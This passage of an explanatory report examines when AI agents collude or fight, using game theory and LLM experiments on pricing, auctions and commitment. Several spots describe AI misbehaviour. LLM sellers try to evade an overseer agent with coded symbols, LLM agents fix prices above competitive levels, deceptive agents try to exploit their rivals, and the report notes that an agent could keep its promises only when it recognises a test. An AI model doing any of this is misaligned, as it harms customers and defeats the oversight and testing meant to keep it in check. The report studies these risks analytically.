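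The result depends partly on the bargainers having only two possible deals. When they can offer any split and know what the other side wants, most models predict that they will agree immediately. With private information, models can predict either immediate agreement or delay. Exchanging offers faster may not help AI agents much. Fearon cites work by Abreu and Gul showing that when bargainers are unsure of each other's strategies, very rapid offers still lead to a contest over who can hold out longer.

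Delay affects outsiders differently depending on what the agents are trying to agree on. Customers may go on paying competitive prices while sellers argue over how to divide a market, but agents arguing over the terms of a truce continue to waste resources until they agree.

### Language models that could attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini in a simple game of war and peace. In each period, every agent chose either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving them numerical values: attacking a peaceful rival, peace on both sides, attacks by both sides, and being attacked while doing nothing.

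All games lasted at most ten periods, but agents knew this in only one version. Each version had 80 games, 20 for each model.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Of those, attacks in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Two agents, told there are exactly 10 periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

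The known ending had the largest effect. Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent version, but all 20 of its games ended in an attack when it knew there would be ten periods. Most attacks came at the start, as the argument about a known last round predicts, and only one pair of agents kept the peace until period 10. GPT-5.2 also became more aggressive under a deadline in Payne's nuclear crises. But the phrase "exactly 10 periods" may have led the models to treat the game as a textbook problem. Gemini, for instance, wrote that it would "use backward induction", or reason back from the last round. The models might not reason this way in a business setting where nobody presented the situation as a game.

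Adding a third agent raised the rate of war for every model. Some increase would be expected even if each agent were no more aggressive, because one more agent could attack. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from about 49 percent to 62 percent. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking would bring its best outcome if the others did nothing and avoid its worst if any of them attacked.

Chupilkin credits communication with allowing the agents to signal and return restraint. But reading reassuring messages can't explain most of the drop in attacks, because agents could read each other's messages only from period 2 onward, and nearly all the wars in the version with messages began in period 1. Once a game reached period 2, war was rare with or without messages. The prospect of talking later may have made agents more willing to wait, or writing a public message may have made them more cooperative.

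These games don't show whether repetition brings peace or raises the stakes. In some games the agents knew when play would end, and in others they didn't, but Chupilkin never varied how long they could expect to keep playing. An attack also ended the game, so the victim couldn't retaliate and the attacker couldn't use its victory to gain more.

### Separating the two effects

An experiment could test both effects by changing only what happens after an attack. Suppose two agents each earn 400 in a round if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it earns 700 and its rival earns nothing. If both attack, each earns 100. The researchers would tell the agents the chance of another round, set at 0, 0.75 or 0.9. At 0.75 and 0.9, neither agent would know which round would be last.

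In one version, both agents would return at full strength after every round. An agent gains by attacking if there is only one round, but the threat of permanent retaliation can deter attacks once the chance of another round is at least 0.5. In the other version, an agent that attacked alone would eliminate its rival and earn 800 in every later round. The gain from attacking a peaceful rival would then be 300 if there were no later rounds and 3,900 if the chance of another round were 0.9.

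When there are no future rounds, the two versions have identical payoffs, so any difference in behavior would have to come from the wording or from chance. As the game got longer, agents that understood the payoffs should attack less in the first version but not in the second. If they attacked less in both, they would probably be treating a long game as a reason to cooperate without considering what an attack could win them.

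## Does transparency help cartels or prevent fights?

An agent can punish a rival only for actions it notices. The patience thresholds for the cartel and the truce assumed that each side immediately sees what the other has done, but real rivals often don't. They may see each other's actions, such as prices or spending on lawyers, know each other's strength and aims, or read each other's messages. They can have any of these kinds of information without the others. For example, a shop's prices are usually public, but its costs and its agent's instructions are not.

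### Secret discounts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that sellers want to collude and asked why they often can't. He argued that collusion is hard to police because sellers lack information about what their rivals charge. A seller that undercuts openly invites retaliation. If it gives customers a secret discount instead, its rivals see only that their own sales have fallen, which can also happen by chance.

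*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting a cheater in a cartel to spotting a loaded die. Suppose a player using a fair die loses about 15 rounds in 50 on average. The player would still lose 20 or more of 50 rounds about 8 percent of the time and 40 or more of 100 about 2 percent of the time, but would almost never lose 400 or more of 1,000. Although the loss rate is 40 percent in each case, only the 1,000 rounds are enough to settle whether the die is loaded. A cartel member must likewise wait for enough evidence of cheating, and the cheater keeps its extra sales in the meantime.

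### Price wars without cheating

A cartel can survive even if nobody can see cheating directly, as Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, show. In their model, several firms sell the same product, and each privately decides how much to produce. They all see the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand that none of them can observe. A low price could mean that somebody overproduced or that customers wanted less. The firms follow a rule:

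1. Each firm produces less than it would under competition, which keeps the price high.
2. If the price falls below an agreed level, called the trigger price, every firm switches to its competitive output.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, they all cut output again.

A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The rule is a Nash equilibrium if the expected loss from that extra risk cancels the gain. Every firm then keeps to its quota, but demand eventually falls far enough to set off a price war anyway. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they still fight, because overproducing would be profitable if low prices didn't trigger price wars.

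Let *c* be a firm's average profit in a collusive round, *n* its competitive profit, *f* the chance that a collusive round triggers a price war, and *T* the number of rounds from the trigger until collusion resumes. Membership is then worth

*V* = *n*/(1 − δ) + (*c* − *n*)/(1 − δ + *f*(δ − δᵀ)).

The first term is what the firm would earn by competing forever. The second is its gain from collusion, which shrinks as price wars become longer or more frequent.

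A simplified version fits the two-seller market. Suppose the sellers can't see each other's prices, δ is 0.9, and no customers turn up in one round out of ten. A seller with no sales can't tell whether its rival undercut it. Both charge 20 until either sells nothing, then charge 10 for two rounds and start again. A collusive round earns each seller 450 on average, so *V* is 450/(0.1 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.729)), or about 3,843. A seller that undercuts earns 900 on average in that round, and collusion resumes three rounds later, so undercutting is worth 900 + 0.729 × 3,843, or about 3,701. That is less than *V*, so neither seller undercuts, but they still spend a sixth of all rounds in a price war. If they could see each other's prices, they wouldn't need price wars, and *V* would be 4,500.

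Price wars therefore don't show that a cartel has failed. Green and Porter rejected the view that authorities can leave such industries alone because competition is already breaking up the cartel. In their model, collusion and conflict are part of the same equilibrium, since occasional wars make cheating unprofitable. These wars don't escalate, because they last a fixed time and the firms don't answer each other with ever costlier moves.

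Green and Porter think the model fits the American rail freight industry of the 1880s. With numbers close to the estimates for that industry, a price war in the model breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. They concede that few industries meet all their assumptions, such as that firms cannot divide up the market or punish one suspect without punishing everyone. They also assume that the firms agreed explicitly, because firms could hardly arrive at such an elaborate rule without communicating.

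Hidden actions also made punishment harder for language models in the simulated asset market that Tran and Yu used. When models told to punish deviations could see each other's orders, they responded clearly to a forced deviation. A model with the same instructions that saw only total orders, mixed with random trades, showed no clear response, and the deviation was profitable. But visibility alone didn't create a cartel, since models that weren't told to punish didn't do so even when they could see each other's orders.

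### Concrete prices in Denmark

If secrecy undermines cartels, publishing prices could help them. Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete used to give customers confidential discounts off their list prices, typically of a quarter or more. In October 1993, the country's Competition Council decided to publish what 18 plants in three regions actually charged, hoping that builders would shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices for the published grades of concrete instead rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent.

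The change was sharpest around Aarhus. The Council released its first figures in April 1994, and prices at the four plants studied there rose by 20 to 25 percent between April and July. The variation in the plants' prices around their average fell from as much as 30 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the largest discounts disappeared.

The recovery in construction at the time doesn't explain the jump well, because concrete makers had plenty of spare capacity, wages hardly moved, and cement, their main raw material, became cheaper. Prices also rose less around Copenhagen, where the Council published figures for only half the plants. Albaek and colleagues admit their data are thin, since they had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the Council published nothing. Their explanation is still the most plausible, because a general recovery gives rival plants no obvious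 reason to converge on the same price. The Council stopped publishing the figures in 1996.

The industry's own trade association could hardly have done this job, because a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to misreport its prices. The Council took its figures from invoices instead. Agents that sell online can check many of each other's prices without a third party, but not the discounts they offer privately.

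### Why faster reactions can hurt a cartel

Frequent price changes make a cartel easier to sustain if its members can see cheating. If the evidence is noisy, moving faster can make collusion harder. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) prove this for two firms that sell the same product. As the time between the firms' moves shrinks toward zero, the gains from collusion vanish if information arrives as a continuous noisy stream and depends only on their total output.

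Overproduction shifts the accumulated evidence in proportion to time, while random noise grows only with the square root of time. Firms that review the evidence 100 times a year instead of once therefore get a signal one-tenth as strong relative to the noise at each review. To deter cheating between reviews, they have to start price wars on weak evidence, and the false alarms use up the gains from colluding. In the paper's numerical example, full collusion would raise profits 12.5 percent above the competitive level, but firms that move 100 times a year can gain at most about 1.5 percent.

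The firms would do better to wait for evidence to build up, but flexible firms can't easily commit to waiting. If the first half of a long review period goes well, each firm knows that a price war is unlikely and has more reason to overproduce in the second half.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz use the cartel in lysine, an amino acid, to illustrate the problem. Its members first tried to hold a target price, but when the price fell they could only blame each other. They then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less. The monthly figures arrived more slowly than prices, but they showed which company had cheated.

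In a laboratory experiment, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo's *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* varied how long players had to wait before changing their output in a market with noisy prices, and found that quick reactions no longer helped them collude. So fast agents that can see each other's posted prices are well placed to run a cartel, but fast agents that see only a fluctuating market price may find it harder than slow ones would.

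### Knowing the other side's strength

Hammond and colleagues list private information among the factors that can lead AI agents into conflict, as Fearon did for states. It can cause conflict by leading both sides to overrate their chances of winning. Suppose two agents want a prize worth 1,000, and a fight would cost each of them 150. Each thinks it would win with probability 0.7, so each expects 0.7 × 1,000 − 150 = 550 from fighting and insists on at least that much. Their demands add up to 1,100, so no split of the prize satisfies both.

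Now suppose they compare evidence and agree that each has an even chance. Each will accept 0.5 × 1,000 − 150 = 350, and any split that gives one of them between 350 and 650 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. In general, with *p* and *q* as the two agents' estimates of their own chances, a deal exists if

1,000 × (*p* + *q*) − 300 ≤ 1,000, or *p* + *q* ≤ 1.3.

Accurate estimates add up to 1, but because fighting is costly, the agents can be somewhat overconfident and still reach a deal. If a fight cost each agent only 50, the limit would be 1.1, and less overconfidence would be enough to rule out a deal.

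Agents can also reach a deal when they are unevenly matched. If both knew that A would win with probability 0.8, A would accept at least 650 and B at least 50, which leaves the same room for a deal as before. But B would rather have A believe that the odds were even, so a weak agent has a reason to resist inspection. Inspection can also provoke a fight. In the earlier example, A attacked because B was growing, and it would have had no reason to hurry if it hadn't known about that growth.

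Learning a rival's aims can also help end a fight, as it did in many of the truces in Anthropic's codebase experiment. This kind of knowledge helps a cartel mainly in setting terms. Sellers that know each other's costs can agree on a price and quotas more easily, but they can still fail to detect a secret discount.

### Sellers that could send messages

Agents can tell each other about their actions or strength, but they have reasons to lie about both. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tests what messages add in a market where buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played five sellers, whose cost was 80 per lot, and five buyers, who valued each lot at 100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. Every seller could send the other sellers one message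 per round in ten sessions, and sellers couldn't message each other in another ten.

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. A second model, which read the sellers' private reasoning but not their messages, also found more signs of coordination. The table gives averages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | With messages | Without messages |
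|---|---|---|
| Trade price | 90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | 87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
| Sellers' total profit | 451 (381 to 521) | 613 (385 to 919) |

On average, the sellers with messages earned less. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they made roughly 43 of a possible 150 trades per session, compared with 79 for the sellers without messages. Coordination may have raised their asking prices so high that buyers often refused, which would have hurt buyers without helping sellers. But the intervals overlap for both price and profit, so the differences could be due to chance.

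The results are also weak evidence of a cartel. Agrawal and colleagues treat 90 as the competitive price, but with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between 80 and 100 would balance supply and demand. They also didn't force a seller to cheat to see whether the others would punish it. When Tran and Yu gave traders a message channel, the traders mostly proposed acting together, but none made threats or responded to a deviation. Agents may not need a channel to match prices, since those in Anthropic's pricing game kept matching prices after they lost their channel.

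It also matters who else can read the messages. In another version of the auction, the sellers knew that an overseer agent was reading theirs. Once the overseer gave their messages its highest score for collusion, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time. Some tried to coordinate with a tilde or a downward arrow. The average trade price fell to 86.24, clearly below the 90.52 in sessions with unmonitored messages, though the drop could be due to being watched, the shorter messages, or both. The overseer made almost no difference when a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins. Prices then averaged 96.16 with the overseer and 96.26 without it.

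### Policing a truce and policing a cartel

Visible actions help agents keep a truce for the same reason that they help sellers keep a cartel. Suppose two firms' agents have agreed to stop sabotaging each other, and one firm's servers go down. If its agent can't tell an attack from an accident, it faces the same problem as the sellers in Green and Porter's model. It must sometimes retaliate for accidents, because otherwise its rival would gain from sabotage. Similarly, in Payne's nuclear crises, a side couldn't tell when an accident had escalated its rival's action. Clear evidence of who did what would prevent such retaliation, and everyone would be better off. In the two-seller market, it would also prevent price wars, but those are the only rounds in which customers pay no more than cost.

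Openness about strength and aims mostly prevents fights, because it corrects mistaken beliefs but doesn't expose cheating. Messages can help agents agree on a truce or a cartel, but they may still break the agreement. An authority that wanted peace without cartels would therefore gain more from exposing sabotage and helping rivals judge each other's strength than from publishing every seller's discounts. If agents could read each other's source code, it would be harder to allow one kind of openness without the other, because the code might reveal both what a rival wants and how it would respond to cheating.

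## Does the power to commit prevent fights or start them?

An agent that lets its rival read its source code can show in advance how it will act. People can rarely do this. A manager may promise not to cut prices, but her competitors can't check whether she means it. If she hands the decision to a program and shares its code, they can read the code and run a copy to see how it reacts. They still need to know that this is the program that will run and that she can't replace it later. Most of the theory assumes both.

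Commitments of this kind could remove one of the causes of war that Fearon described. They could also enforce collusion, as the threat of later punishment does in a cartel.

### Programs that read each other

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces program equilibrium to Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced it in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the program reads the other player's code before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one.

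Tennenholtz's best-known program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The same rule works in both the two-seller market and the contest over a prize of 1,000, even if the agents meet only once.

| | Market | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| If the programs are identical | Charge 20 | Spend nothing |
| If they differ | Charge 10 | Spend 250 |
| Each agent earns when both use the rule | 500 | 500 |
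| Most an agent can earn with another program | 0 | 250 |
| Outsiders' loss compared with no commitment | 1,000 | 0 |

Without commitments, the cartel needed a discount factor of at least 1/2 and the truce at least 2/3. With commitments, the agents don't need any patience, because a program that detects a different program responds in the same round. These programs support a truce and a cartel equally well, regardless of who pays.

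### Beyond exact copies

Exact matching is brittle. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two agents following this rule will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Rival firms that buy software from different suppliers would almost never have matching agents.

Later programs predict what the rival will do instead of checking how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, uses mathematical proof to make that prediction. In a version that Duclaux and colleagues analyze, a program defects unless it finds a proof, below a set length, that its rival will cooperate.

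Two such programs can cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", it can prove the claim. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. Their code makes them cooperate if they find a proof that they will, so the theorem's condition holds and a proof exists. If the programs can search through long enough proofs, they find it and cooperate. A rival that always defects can't exploit them, because there is no valid proof that it will cooperate.

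What a program does when it can't prove how its rival will act matters a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues show that two programs defect against each other if each cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, even though this rule sounds friendlier than demanding proof of cooperation. When a program with this rule meets one that demands proof of cooperation, the first cooperates and the second defects.

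A program can also simulate its rival, an approach associated with Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019). If two programs simulate each other, the process never ends. One solution is for each program to cooperate 5 percent of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise to cooperate only if the simulated rival does. The chain of simulations then stops after 20 steps on average, and two such programs always cooperate. In the market, such a program could charge 20 when it cooperates and 10 when it runs a simulation and the rival charges less than 20. A seller that always charged 19 would then make sales only in the 5 percent of cases when the program charged 20 without running a simulation, so it would earn 45 on average instead of 500.

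These methods suit short programs better than language models, whose behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Even for short programs, Duclaux and colleagues call the proof search computationally impractical and work out the results mathematically instead. A language model could write a simple program to make the decision, but that would give up the flexibility that made the model useful.

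### When agents see only part of each other

Agents may know only which company made their rival, or how it behaved in tests. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight hand-written programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the rival's identity that a signal removed. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that its rival was one it would cooperate with.

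In one set of simulations, programs that required 80 percent confidence always defected in equilibrium when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 percent confidence needed a transparency of 0.14. The sharp threshold may not carry over to other agents. It also depends on an unproven assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, there is no single threshold.

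More generally, if each agent can change its behavior without changing what its rival sees, partial transparency adds no stable outcomes beyond those that would exist without commitments. Testing an agent may therefore not be enough, because an agent that can tell a test from a real negotiation could keep its promises only in the test.

### Too many possible deals

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that when two players can make conditional commitments, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee itself alone. Each player can still choose to play without a commitment. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to agents with private information. An agent could, for example, reveal a weakness only to a rival that has committed not to exploit it.

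Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this theorem doesn't predict which outcome the players will reach. Two sellers could split their joint profit of 1,000 evenly, 700 to 300, or 300 to 700. Each would like to be the first to commit to the split it prefers.

### Racing to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this temptation can lead to disaster. Agents that care only about consequences will threaten a rival that might give in, and will give in to threats they believe. An agent therefore gains by committing before it learns of its rival's commitments. Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. The first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

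The same thing can happen when agents divide money. DiGiovanni (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Because verification takes time, both may do so before either sees what the other has done.

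Suppose the resource is worth 1,000. Each agent can lock in a demand for 600 or wait. If both wait, they split the resource evenly. If only one waits, it accepts the remaining 400. If both lock in 600, they fight. Each then has an even chance of winning the whole resource and loses 150 in the fight either way, so each expects 350.

| | B locks in 600 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 600 | A 350, B 350 | A 600, B 400 |
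| A waits | A 400, B 600 | A 500, B 500 |

A does better by locking in unless B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each locks in two-thirds of the time. They fight in four cases out of nine and average about 433 each, compared with 500 each if both waited.

More credible commitments wouldn't help here, because the agents fight exactly when both commitments are binding. Clifton also warns that making threats more credible could lead agents to threaten more often.

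One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking it through. He imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it slightly differently, and end up at war when they meet years later. Another objection is that people rarely fight ruinously over threats. He answers that an AI could bind itself far more easily than a person could, by changing its code, and might worry less about its reputation. But he isn't certain the problem is big, and doesn't claim that disaster is the default.

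*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that an agent avoid simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

Another proposal is to make excessive demands unprofitable. An agent that considers 500 fair could accept a demand for 600 slightly less than 60 percent of the time and fight otherwise. Its rival would then expect slightly less than 500 from demanding 600. In the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a reader expects smart agents to solve the problem with a policy like this. The reply is that the rival may have locked in its demand earlier, when it expected a softer policy.

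### Losing a fight without having one

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy in 2022 that they call a safe Pareto improvement. It changes how agents bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with, and it doesn't require the agents to agree on what is fair.

For example, the two agents could agree to make the same demands as before but to simulate any fight and honor the result. With even odds, a simulated fight is worth 500 to each agent, while a real one is worth 350. If each agent still locked in 600 two-thirds of the time, its average payoff would rise from 433 to 500. Anthropic's agents held a similar tournament to settle their dispute over a codebase, except that nothing bound the losers to accept the result.

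Another version deflects threats by giving the agent a surrogate goal, which makes it treat a threat to do something harmless as seriously as a threat to do real damage. If a rival carries out the harmless threat, the agent's principal loses nothing of value. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models and stresses that the goal must be credible, because a rival has no reason to make the harmless threat unless it expects the agent to respond.

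The main objection is that making fights less destructive encourages agents to demand more. If a clash is worth 500 to each agent instead of 350, A does better by committing to demand 600, whatever B does. This is harmless if B also accepts simulated fights, but if B doesn't, A is now more likely to start a real one. B may also refuse simulated fights if it expects them to make A demand more.

DiGiovanni considers requiring each agent to make the same demands it would have made if its rival had refused the remedy. That would remove the incentive to demand more from a rival that accepts the remedy, but the rival would have to verify what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. The two might also insist on different remedies, which would give them something new to fight over. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton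 and Macé, 2024) shows that each player prefers a form of renegotiation under certain assumptions about its beliefs, so the objection doesn't always rule the remedy out.

The remedy can also harm third parties. Two sellers that simulated a price war instead of fighting one would earn more, but their customers would lose the low prices of a real price war.

### What language models do with each other's code

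*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can use this kind of transparency, starting with how well they understand strategic code. Models read 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and still right 84 percent of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

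The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost two points when the rival took a coin of that player's color. Each pairing had ten runs. In each run, the agents wrote new programs ten times, and each pair of programs played for ten rounds. A program received its rival's current code when play began, but the agent writing it had seen only the rival's previous program.

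Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff. Cooperative agents also had to avoid deception and exploitation, while deceptive agents were allowed to deceive when it helped. All three types generally earned most against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but didn't do much better than them.

The researchers also calculated which types would spread if successful ones became more common. Agents that only maximized their payoff took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could persist, depending on the starting mix.

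These results are weaker evidence about commitment than the setup suggests, because a program playing ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading its rival's code. The agents' programs read their rivals' code most in the first set of games and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple rules that responded to past moves. A single-round game would be a better test, because reading the rival's code would be the only way to respond to it.

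The agents could also rewrite their programs after every set of games, so none could permanently lock in a demand. The experiment therefore doesn't test commitment races. DiGiovanni plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. So far he has reported only informally that current models mostly reason poorly about these remedies.

### Before or after inspection

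If both principals submit programs that insist on 600 from any rival, the programs will fight even though each reads the other perfectly before acting. To prevent that fight, the agents must be able to inspect each other's proposed commitments before they become binding.

In the example, an agent that sees its rival's binding demand for 600 before making its own will accept 400, because fighting is worth only 350. If both see each other's demands while they can still change them, neither has to fight, though both may hold out for better terms. But an agent that expects its rival to wait can gain 100 by locking in its demand before they see each other's. The agents therefore need a way to void early commitments, such as a contract or a shared platform that accepts only programs both sides have read. But two sellers could also use that platform to agree on a price.

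## Which market structures favour collusion?

The thresholds, which are 1/2 for the two-seller cartel and 2/3 for the two-agent truce, rise with the number of agents. They also depend on whether new rivals can enter, how many markets the agents share, and how much the agents differ.

### The number of rivals

With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit, while the reward for undercutting stays the same. If *n* sellers all charge 20, each earns 1,000/*n* a round. A seller that undercuts slightly earns almost 1,000 once and nothing afterwards, so the cartel holds if

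(1,000/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, or δ ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*.

In the contest, *n* agents that spend nothing also get 1,000/*n* each. If the truce breaks down, each nets only 1,000/*n*², so the truce holds if

(1,000/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000 + (1,000/*n*²) × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1).

Both results follow from a general formula in *Sustainability of Collusion and Market Transparency in a Sequential Search Market* (2021). The minimum δ is the one-round gain from cheating divided by the difference between the profit from cheating and the profit under punishment. Five agents need a δ of 0.80 for the cartel and 0.83 for the truce, while ten need 0.90 and 0.91. The two values get closer as the number of agents grows because a contest among many agents leaves them with almost nothing, which makes it nearly as harsh a punishment as a price war.

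Programs that change prices every hour should pass even the thresholds for ten agents. If large groups of them still fail to collude, it is more likely because they can't agree on a price or can't tell who cheated.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) put two to five copies of an open DeepSeek model into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They report prices 22, 36, 11 and 3 percent above the competitive level for two, three, four and five sellers. But they measure every group against the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, and the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gives 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the demand formula implies about 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five. The table uses these figures as the competitive prices for the larger groups.

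| Sellers | Competitive price | Average price charged | Rise | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 15% | Not within 1,000 |

Larger groups took longer to settle, but four sellers raised prices as much as two did, and five still charged well above the competitive price. Three sellers did best, settling on 2.00. This is exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge under the demand formula, though the agents may simply have chosen a round number. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models with two and three sellers, and at least one model kept prices above the competitive level in both cases, so a third seller is weak protection for customers.

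### Customers and newcomers

Agents that divide a fixed fund have nobody to overcharge, so they can gain jointly only by spending less on fighting over it. When agents can overcharge outsiders, the amount depends on the outsiders' alternatives. If customers in the market example could buy a substitute for 12, the sellers could charge no more than 12, and their joint profit would fall from 1,000 to 200. But the cartel would be no less stable, because the reward for undercutting would shrink in the same proportion.

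New sellers can break a cartel. Suppose that anyone can open a shop, that running one costs 100 a round, and that the cartel admits every newcomer. With five sellers, each nets 100 a round, while a seller that cheats nets almost 900 once. If the sellers leave the market when the cartel collapses, sustaining collusion requires a δ of at least 0.89, compared with 0.80 when shops cost nothing to run. Joining is profitable up to the ninth seller, at which point each nets about 11 a round and the threshold is 0.99.

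Customers keep paying 20 until the cartel breaks. The sellers spend up to 900 of their 1,000 on running duplicate shops, the kind of waste a contest produces. Easy entry helps customers only if somebody lowers the price, and a newcomer may not. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, if the first seller in a market uses a no-swap-regret program, many natural responses by the second lead to high prices.

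### Meeting in several markets

Rivals that meet in several markets can punish cheating in one by cutting prices in all of them. *Multimarket Contact, Merger, and Airline Collusion* (2024) traces this idea to Bernheim and Whinston, who argued in 1990 that such contact makes collusion easier to sustain.

Contact across two identical markets helps two sellers collude only if they split the markets unevenly. With even splits, cheating in both markets doubles the gain as well as the loss. A seller with a share *s* of a market earns 1,000*s* a round from the cartel and almost 1,000 from cheating once, so it stays loyal only if δ is at least 1 − *s*. Suppose seller A has 70 percent of one market and 30 percent of another, while B has the reverse. If each market has its own cartel, the smaller seller in each stays loyal only if δ is at least 0.7. If one cartel covers both markets, each seller earns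 1,000 a round in total and could get almost 2,000 by cheating in both, so a δ of 0.5 is enough.

An agent that manages thousands of products for a retailer may meet the same rival in thousands of small markets. According to Lee's description of *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, each of two firms withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Competition would also produce some specialization like this, so the pattern alone doesn't establish collusion.

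### Unequal patience and unequal data

Rivals with different horizons can still collude if each seller gets a market share of at least 1 − δ. A seller with a δ of 0.4 needs 60 percent of the market, and one with a δ of 0.9 needs 10 percent. An even split between these two would fail, but collusion could hold if the impatient seller got between 60 and 90 percent. A seller that cares only about the current round would need the whole market.

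Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with one that cared only about the current round, setting patience (δ) through the prompt, and ran each pairing ten times. Two patient agents charged 1.80 on average, two that cared only about the current round charged 1.47, and a mixed pair charged 1.62. They conclude that differences in patience disrupt coordination. But 1.62 is close to halfway between the matched pairs' prices, so lower average patience alone could explain it. Two agents with the same intermediate patience would have been a better comparison.

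The same problem affects their test of unequal data. When one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other couldn't, the average price was 1.58. In one run they describe in detail, the agent without the data held its price at 1.60 while its rival undercut it at 1.55. Their theory predicts that poor data weakens a cartel. In the two-seller market, if a rival notices undercutting with probability ρ, the cartel needs a δ of 1/(1 + ρ), which rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as ρ falls from 1 to 0.25. But they didn't test a pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices, so the fall in price may be due to missing data rather than inequality.

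The result was less reassuring with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31, and the price fell to 2.09 with unequal data and to 2.00 with unequal patience. All three prices are above the monopoly price of about 1.92. Two sellers that both charge 2.00 earn roughly 40 percent more than two that both charge 2.31, so the difference in patience probably moved prices closer to the price a cartel would choose.

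Other differences had mixed effects. When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, prices did not stabilize within 1,000 rounds and ended 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level, depending on whether the program was still learning. A large and a small DeepSeek model took more than twice as long as two large ones to settle on a price, but that price, 1.78, was almost the same. In the example run, the large model kept prices high early on and later charged slightly less than the small one.

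### Large and small firms

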